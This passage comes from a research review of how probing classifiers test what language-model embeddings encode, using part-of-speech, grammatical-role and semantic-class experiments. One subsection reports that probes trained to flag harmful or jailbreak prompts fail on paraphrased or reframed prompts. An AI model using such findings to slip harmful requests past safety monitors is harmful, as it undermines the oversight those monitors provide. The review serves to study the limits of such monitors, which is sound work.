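An informal check of the results suggested that memorising was the reason. Probes on the input layer learned the simplest links faster, such as the one between a determiner and its noun, probably because "the" has a more stable vector there. The comparison also depended on the size of the vectors. ELMo's static word vectors did worse than its first contextual layer at every training size, but when Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each static vector to a copy of itself, which added no information, the static vectors did better with up to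 2,048 training examples. These results make tiny probes a poor test of what a layer encodes and leave open whether the sixth layer encodes grammar.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also offer another explanation for why part-of-speech probes tend to do best on lower layers and sentence-structure probes on middle ones. Some researchers take this pattern as a sign that BERT analyses language in the traditional order. But adjacent words are easiest to recover in layers 2 and 3, and words two steps away in layer 6. The same pattern could therefore arise because sentence-structure probes need information from more distant words, so the pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

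### Is using the neighbours a shortcut?

People also use neighbouring words to classify a word they haven't seen before. Someone who first meets "gazebo" in "they sat in the gazebo" can tell from "the" that it is a noun. The linguist Zellig Harris, whose 1954 account Cao and colleagues discuss, defined a word's distribution by the units that occur with it and their positions. If word classes depend largely on distribution, a vector that records a word's neighbours contains much of the evidence for its class. A probe that uses this evidence is reading context in the ordinary sense.

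The argument for calling it a shortcut is that the probe itself may have learned from its labelled examples that nouns follow "the". In that case, the language model only had to preserve information about the neighbouring word, which an untrained network can also do. A researcher who concluded that pretraining had taught the model to represent nouns as a class would be attributing to the model what the probe had learned.

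Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction between extracting structure and learning the task. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly agree with them, accepting that restricted probes can so far only show how easy a task is to learn from given vectors.

A probe that relies on neighbouring words seems to be using context, but this need not show that the embeddings encode an abstract category. A researcher could test for the category by training a classifier on the identities of the three words on each side, without a language model. If a probe on BERT did no better than this classifier on unseen words, the neighbours alone would be enough to explain its success. If it did better, the extra accuracy could come from an abstract category, from information about the unseen word learned in pretraining, or from a more convenient encoding of the neighbours. Higher accuracy would therefore not by itself refute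 the context-only hypothesis.

How much the word and its context each matter also depends on the language model. When Cao and colleagues probed for relations between nouns, the nouns themselves tended to matter more in a causal model, which reads from left to right, while their contexts mattered more in a masked model and a diffusion model.

### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

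A researcher can also choose test examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, sorted examples from the English Web Treebank into easy and hard, trained MLP probes on the easy examples and tested them on the hard ones. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on all the examples and tested it on the same hard ones. The control shows how much of a drop in performance comes from the difficulty of the test.

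For part-of-speech tagging, an example counted as easy if the word had its most common tag in the training data. If "walk" was usually a noun, its noun uses stayed in training and its verb uses went into the test, so recalling the label always gave the wrong answer. Accuracy was 23 to 42 points below that of an ordinary probe on an ordinary test, depending on the layer. The control was 11 to 35 points below, so the difficulty of the examples accounted for much of the drop.

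Accuracy was very low in the first layers and clearly better in the higher ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that probes on early layers rely heavily on the word form, while those on later layers use more general information. However, the design also encourages memorising, because each word in the training set has only its most common tag. The word's identity therefore predicts the tag perfectly, and the probe can fit the training data without learning anything else.

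To test how well the probe named grammatical links, they trained it on adjacent words and tested it on words more than four positions apart. Accuracy did not exceed 46% in any layer. It rose to at most 62% when they added links between words two positions apart to the training set, while the control reached 85%. They found no evidence that the probe used linguistic knowledge from the vectors. But links between adjacent words have a different mix of labels from links between distant words. A determiner is often next to its noun, whereas the verb of a subordinate clause is rarely next to the main verb. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from labels that the probe had hardly seen in training.

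Sentence length made much less difference. Long sentences still contain many easy words, and probes trained on short sentences tagged words in long ones almost as well as the control did, usually within 1 or 2 points.

Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that a probe can fail on hard examples even when the vectors contain the relevant information, because it may have learned to use another feature that worked in training. They still consider false positives the greater danger in probing, since classifiers can learn these tasks even from random vectors.

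### Holding out whole topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, used 25,492 arguments on eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes on equal amounts of data from either the same topics as the test or different ones. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition, labelling grammatical relations, and stance detection (judging whether an argument is for, against or neutral).

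The table gives the average change in macro F1 over eight models, and the seen-unseen gap calculated from the averages of five of them.

| Task | Change with new topics | Unseen items, same topics | Unseen items, new topics | Gap, same topics | Gap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.5 points | 14% | 19% | 16 points | 14 points |
| Named entities | −4.5 points | 35% | 49% | 7 points | 7 points |
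| Grammatical links | −1.2 points | 15% | 22% | 2 points | 2 points |

New topics brought more unseen words but barely affected part-of-speech tagging, and the gap between seen and unseen words narrowed slightly. Waldis and colleagues explain that when training and test topics are the same, the remaining unseen words are rare, whereas a new topic adds unseen words that are common within it. The gap for grammatical links is probably small because an unseen pair can still contain a familiar word such as "of".

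The 14 to 16 point gap for parts of speech is much larger than the gaps below 5 points that Rosa, Musil and Mareček found with contextual vectors, but the two are hard to compare. Macro F1 gives a class with a handful of unseen words as much weight as nouns. The labels also came from an automatic tagger, and such taggers make more mistakes on unfamiliar words. Finally, the probes had not learned all they could, since BERT's accuracy rose from 89.2% with 40,000 examples to 93.7% with 320,000.

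DeBERTa's macro F1 on named entities fell from 48.8 to 42.4, but most of that drop had little to do with new words. F1 for amounts of money fell from 96.5 to 0, which alone lowers the average over 17 classes by 96.5 / 17 ≈ 5.7 points. Waldis and colleagues attribute this collapse to the uneven spread of the class across topics, since one topic contained more than half of the amounts.

Stance detection suffered most, losing 11 points on average. In a separate test of a larger model, Llama 2 13B, stance fell from 66.8 to 44.2, while part of speech only fell from 81.0 to 80.6. Words that signal support for nuclear energy are little help in predicting someone's view of gun control, but what makes a word a noun doesn't change with the topic.

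### Unseen words with a familiar partner

Ravichander and colleagues' experiment on category names shows how success on unseen words can overstate what a probe has learned. The experiment had two settings. The narrower word of each test pair, such as "robin", was unseen in both, while the category name, such as "bird", was seen in only one.

| Input to the probe | Category name seen | Category name unseen |
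|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Best static embeddings for both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT vector for the category name only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

The last row is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which rules out Levy and colleagues' shortcut of accepting any pair ending in "animal". The probe that scored 92.8% must therefore have used the vector for "robin", a word it had no labels for. But BERT's lead over static embeddings disappeared when the category was also new, so the probe had not learned a general relation between words and their categories.

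The probe may instead have predicted "yes" by default. False "yes" predictions made up 79.4% of the errors. If that share applies to the harder setting, the probe predicted "yes" for about 83% of the true pairs and 66% of the false ones.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested BERT without a probe. They gave it prompts such as "A robin is a ___" for 576 words and compared the probabilities of nine categories. BERT ranked the right category first for 67.5% of the words with these prompts and for 44.1% with plural prompts, such as "Robins are ___". BERT was right both times for only 36.6% of the words. Choosing the category with the nearest static word2vec embedding was right both times for 43.8%.

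They conclude that BERT's knowledge of categories is not systematic. The plural prompts may be harder for another reason, since an adjective often follows "robins are". But BERT was right for 78.3% of the pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the exact form "X is a Y", which suggests that it partly recalled sentences from pretraining. Testing a probe on unseen words cannot rule out this kind of memorising, because it would have happened during pretraining, before the probe was trained.

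### New wording in large language models

Recent probes often label a whole prompt as harmful, or a whole statement as true. Individual words don't have labels for the probe to memorise, but words and phrases can still be associated with a label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Word counts did less well on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive even though "bad" is negative.

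*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. One probe on Gemma 3 27B labelled most prompts harmless. It caught none of the harmful prompts in one collection and 1.2% in the other, and it wrongly flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in a third.

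Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of prompts but keeping the sentence frame, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the prompts to change the frame, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A test that only held out individual words would not have revealed the probes' reliance on sentence frames.

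*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that researchers can establish what a probe measures only with test cases on which the candidate explanations disagree. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such cases for probes that predict what a request requires, such as looking up outside information. One request gives the number of cables in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The report's title suggests a live inventory search, but the request already contains the answer.

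On 220 misleading requests, probes on four language models beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by 20 to 24 points. Misleading words may still have lowered the probes' accuracy, but the probes must have used something that those classifiers could not. The wording of these requests conflicted with the label, whereas in Wang and colleagues' data it did not conflict with harmfulness. The training data also made it harder for a probe to link a topic to a label, because half of it came from sets of eight requests on the same scenario, one for each combination of labels.

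A probe may fail on new wording because its learned boundary does not carry over or because the vectors themselves separate the classes less clearly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these causes by training new probes on the altered text instead of reusing probes trained on the original. The study probed ten models for whether a statement was true. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but it fell when typos or unusual word order made the text less like ordinary writing. Since these probes had trained on the same kind of altered text, the vectors must have separated true from false less clearly. Earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann had found that truth probes failed on negated statements, but when Haller and colleagues trained non-linear probes on negated statements, the probes did as well on them as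 on the originals. The vectors still separated true from false, and the earlier probes had learned a boundary that did not carry over to negation.

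## Can a probe tell apart two uses of the same word?

A probe that uses only the identity of the word "walk" must give the same answer for "a long walk" and "they walk home". If the test has equal numbers of noun and verb uses, that probe will be right half the time, so any higher accuracy has to come from the rest of the sentence. Unlike the seen-unseen comparison, this test keeps the word the same and changes its context, so differences in frequency or spelling between words cannot explain the result.

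The same test can be run with nouns alone, by comparing a noun used as a subject with the same noun used as an object. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Houghton and colleagues studied both the noun-verb and subject-object distinctions, and measured how a model's vectors combine a word with its use.

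### Splitting a vector into word, class and combination

Houghton and colleagues first average the vectors of each word in each class, so "walk" has one average vector as a noun and another as a verb. They write the average for word i in class c as a sum of four parts:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average over all words and classes. The word part α(i) is how far the word's average lies from μ, and the class part β(c) is how far the class's average lies from μ. The combination part γ(i,c) is whatever remains. If every word changed the same way between noun and verb, γ would be zero.

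This invented example uses two words and a single entry of the vector:

| | Noun | Verb | Word average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| "play" | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Class average | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The overall average μ is 10. The word part is 14 − 10 = 4 for "walk" and −4 for "play", and the class part is −1 for nouns and 1 for verbs. For "walk" as a verb, the sum is 10 + 4 + 1 = 15, but the actual value is 17, so the combination part is 2. For "play" as a verb, the sum is 7 and the actual value is 5, so the combination part is −2. Being a verb raises this entry for "walk" and lowers it for "play".

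To compare the sizes of the parts, we square each part's value in each of the four cells and sum its squares. This gives 64 for the word, 4 for the class and 16 for the combination, or 76%, 5% and 19% of the total.

With real data, each average comes from a limited number of sentences. Because γ is a remainder, chance differences between those sentences would inflate it. To prevent this, Houghton and colleagues divide each word's sentences into two halves, estimate the parts separately in each half, and count only what the two estimates have in common. In simulated vectors with no combination part, the method wrongly detected one about 5% of the time, the error rate they had aimed for.

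### The parts in six language models

They applied the method to three sizes of Pythia, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three sizes of OPT-BabyLM, trained on about 3 billion tokens of language that a child might encounter. The largest models have 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters. All six process text from left to right, so the words after "walk" cannot affect its vector.

For part of speech, they used 78 words that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in their treebanks. For grammatical role, they used 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They counted each inflected form, such as "walk" or "walking", as a separate word.

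At the last layer, the word accounted for 66–85% of the differences between the part-of-speech averages, the class for 5–10%, and the combination for 10–25%. For grammatical role, the shares were 83–90%, 4–8% and 5–9%. (The paper's text gives the two class ranges the other way round, but its tables agree on this order.)

These shares leave out the variation among sentences that use a word in the same class. Including it makes all three shares smaller. The table shows the shares with and without this variation for part of speech in the largest model of each family.

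| Model | Measured as a share of | Word | Class | Combination | Particular sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | Differences between averages | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | Left out |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | All variation among tokens | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Differences between averages | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | Left out |
| Pythia 1.4B | All variation among tokens | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

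A probe can use a class part as small as 2.4% if little else varies in the same direction. In Pythia 1.4B, only about 0.55% of the word part lies along the direction that separates nouns from verbs. That is roughly 0.1% of all variation among tokens, far less than the 2.4% for class. Word identity therefore hardly interferes with the shared difference between nouns and verbs, which should help a probe on unseen words.

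The combination part made up less than 1% of the differences at the input layer and grew towards the last layer, as we would expect if the models build it from context. But some of it may be a by-product of how neural networks compute. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which word and class had purely separate effects. In 45% of runs on those languages, the widest networks with a non-linear hidden layer still showed a detectable, though usually tiny, combination part.

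### A separate probe for each word

Houghton and colleagues then tested whether a probe could recover a word's class without the difference that all words share:

1. Average all noun tokens and all verb tokens. The difference between the two averages is the shared class direction.
2. Remove the component along that direction from every token's vector.
3. Take equal numbers of noun and verb uses of one word, such as "walk", and train a linear probe on four-fifths of them.
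4. Test the probe on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every use has served as a test.
5. Repeat for each word and average the accuracies.

They ran the same procedure with the class labels shuffled within each word. These are the results at the last layer:

| Model | Category | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | Part of speech | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Part of speech | 0.94 | 0.50 |
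| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | Grammatical role | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Grammatical role | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Each test uses only one word, so a probe could not get these scores by recalling that word's usual label. The vectors must contain information about the context. After step 2, the average noun and verb vectors are the same, so a single linear probe for all 78 words has no overall difference to learn. Probes trained on one word at a time still separated its uses, some with only 16 training examples. At least part of the information about class must therefore take a different form in different words.

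The change in a word's embedding between noun and verb uses may not be unique to that word. "Walk" and "run" might change in the same way, and a non-linear probe might find a pattern common to many words, because the procedure removes only one direction.

The probes could also have relied on traces of neighbouring words, the shortcut that Kunz and Kuhlmann warn about. Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the combination part from the vector of the preceding word, then tested it on words it had not been trained on. At the last layer it predicted 8–21% of the combination part, so most of that part is not simple carry-over. But this estimate does not show how much of the probes' accuracy came from neighbouring words, because a probe may need only a small part of the vector to reach 94%, and each token's vector also contains details of its own sentence that the averages smooth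 out.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, hold word identity constant in another way, which works for all words, including those with only one label. They train one probe on a word's static embedding joined to its contextual vector, and another on the static embedding joined to zeros. The difference in their scores measures what the contextual vector adds. In part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, the first contextual layer alone scored 0.20 bits above static embeddings, and the second 0.16. When the probe also received the static embedding, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead over the second.

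This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer did better partly because word identity is easier to read there. In RoBERTa, too, the part-of-speech information that static embeddings lack lasted into deeper layers, while the information that static embeddings already supply declined. But this method does not separate seen from unseen words, so it cannot show whether the added information takes the same form in both.

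Neither method shows whether the language model's predictions depend on the difference between two uses of a word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested this by copying a word's vector from one sentence into another and letting the model continue. They used words with two meanings, such as "bank", in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. Copying the vector in late layers moved the model's predictions towards those for the sentence it came from, even though the word's two vectors were more alike in those layers than in the middle layers.

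One of the example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", could not contribute to this result. The words up to "bank" are identical, so a left-to-right model gives "bank" the same vector in both. A test of two uses in such a model works only if the words that distinguish them come before the word being tested.

### How a probe that uses context can still have a gap

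Suppose a probe in the invented example is trained only on "walk" and learns to label any value above 14 a verb. It labels both uses of "walk" correctly, which it can do only by using context. For "play", the values are 7 and 5, so the probe labels both uses nouns and is right half the time. The gap between seen and unseen words is 50 points, even though the probe never relied on a stored label.

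A real probe trains on thousands of words and can use the class direction they share, so the effect should be much smaller. But if the probe also learns how the embeddings of particular words change with context, it will do better on those words than on unseen ones. An accuracy gap between seen and unseen words can therefore appear even when the probe uses context.

The size of this effect is unknown because Houghton and colleagues did not test a probe on words left out of its training. A researcher could train a probe on 77 of their 78 words, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each word. They could then test a second probe, also trained on other uses of the test word, on the same tokens. The difference in accuracy would show how much training on the word helps.

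Some evidence suggests that the signal depends on the word itself in larger models. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* breaks vectors from Llama 3 8B into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any token. The features that best identify verbs were also active on some nouns, which the paper links to pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink". Some of these features seem to respond to the word "drink" whether it is used as a verb or a noun.

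For grammatical role, however, a single probe can work well across nouns. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained MLP probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They then swapped the subject and object in test sentences, so that "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef". Probes on the higher layers of BERT classified the nouns accurately in both versions. Because the two versions contain the same words, the probes must have used information about word order, and BERT must encode this information in a similar enough way across nouns for one probe to detect it.

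The early layers gave a different result. Papadimitriou and colleagues separated typical nouns, whose role matched what a probe would guess from the word alone, from atypical ones. Accuracy on typical nouns was high from the first layer, but on atypical nouns the probes predicted the word's usual role in the early layers and became accurate only in later layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so average accuracy was high in every layer and hid this change.

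When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words had moved by up to two places, accuracy on untypical nouns was close to chance, so a noun's rough position in the sentence was not enough for the probes to succeed. But the swap changes which words stand next to each noun, so a probe could still have used the neighbours' positions.

### Semantic classes of words the probe has never seen

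Earlier work on meaning tested probes on unseen words, including words with several uses. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used Wikipedia links to label nouns with one or more of 34 classes, such as food, person and organisation. "Apple", for example, belongs to both food and organisation. They randomly divided the words into training and test sets of 44,250 each. In each set, half the words had one class and half had several.

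Earlier work probed static embeddings, which can show only that "apple" is used somewhere for the fruit and somewhere for the company. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) took the same words and asked which class applied in a particular sentence, such as whether "Airheads" meant the candy or the film. They trained a separate MLP probe for each class on each layer of BERT.

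The best layers reached an F1 of almost 0.85, although none of the test words had occurred as labelled words in training. The score rose from layer to layer and levelled off near the top layer. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because a probe got credit for a word in a given class if it was right in at least half the sentences. For example, "Airheads" occurred as a film in 47 sentences, so 24 correct answers were enough.

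Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of context by limiting how many surrounding words BERT received. When it received only the target word, all layers did about equally badly. Most of the improvement came from the first two to four words on each side. For instance, in "The Azande speak Zande", the probe needed the word "speak" to tell that "Zande" was a language and not a people. Success on these unseen words therefore depended partly on context, unlike the success of probes that tag unseen words from static embeddings.

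Zhao and colleagues did not report separate scores for words with one class and words with several, but we can work out each group's share of the test set. Of the 77,706 word-class pairs, 22,125 come from single-class words, which have one pair each. The other 55,581 pairs, or 72%, come from words with several classes, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those words.

They also trained the whole of BERT to tag parts of speech, rather than probing a frozen model. Accuracy was 88.6% when each word could draw only on itself, 97.3% when it could draw on two positions on either side, and 97.7% without a limit. The limit applied within each of BERT's 12 layers, so information from further away could still reach a word over several layers. The 97.3% therefore does not show that two positions on either side are enough.

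### Four kinds of test word

Dividing test words by both familiarity and number of labels gives four groups. Each one tests something different.

| | Words with one label | Words with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seen words | "River", always a noun. A stored label and a general feature give the same answer, so success does not distinguish them. | "Walk", with both uses in training. Success on both uses requires context, but the probe may have learned how this particular word changes. |
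| Unseen words | "Gazebo". The probe has no stored label, but the word's similarity to known nouns may be enough without context. | "Drink", if the researcher keeps it out of training. Success on both uses requires context in a form that carries over from other words. |

Arora, May and colleagues (2020) examined both distinctions separately in *Contextual Embeddings*. They compared BERT with random static embeddings on CoNLL named entities. BERT's lead was 7.7 points larger on the half of the words with more labels in training than on the other half, and 5.0 points larger on the half that occurred less often in training than on the half that occurred more often.

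When Arora and colleagues replaced the random embeddings with GloVe, a set of pretrained static embeddings, BERT's lead was usually still larger on ambiguous language, but it was about the same on text with many unseen words as on text with few. This fits the table. Pretrained static embeddings already help with an unseen word that has one label, while ambiguous words need context. The evidence is indirect because the embeddings were fed into networks that could read the surrounding words, whereas a probe receives one vector at a time.

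Ordinary test sets contain few unseen words with several labels, because words like "drink" are common and usually appear in training. Rosa, Musil and Mareček's sentence split excludes nearly all of them for the same reason. To test a probe on such words, a researcher has to hold chosen words out of training, as Bisazza and Tump did, but include the ambiguous ones that they left out.

The test should also contain equal numbers of each use of a word. If 80% of the test tokens of "drink" are verbs, a probe that always labels "drink" as a verb scores 80% without using context. With equal numbers, a probe that always gives a word the same label scores 50% on that word, whichever label it gives.

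Scores on each word's less common use can help explain a gap in accuracy between seen and unseen words. A probe that recalls a seen word's usual label gets these uses wrong, so it should do worse on them for seen words than for unseen ones. If a probe does better on the less common uses of seen words, it has probably learned how the embeddings of those words change with context.
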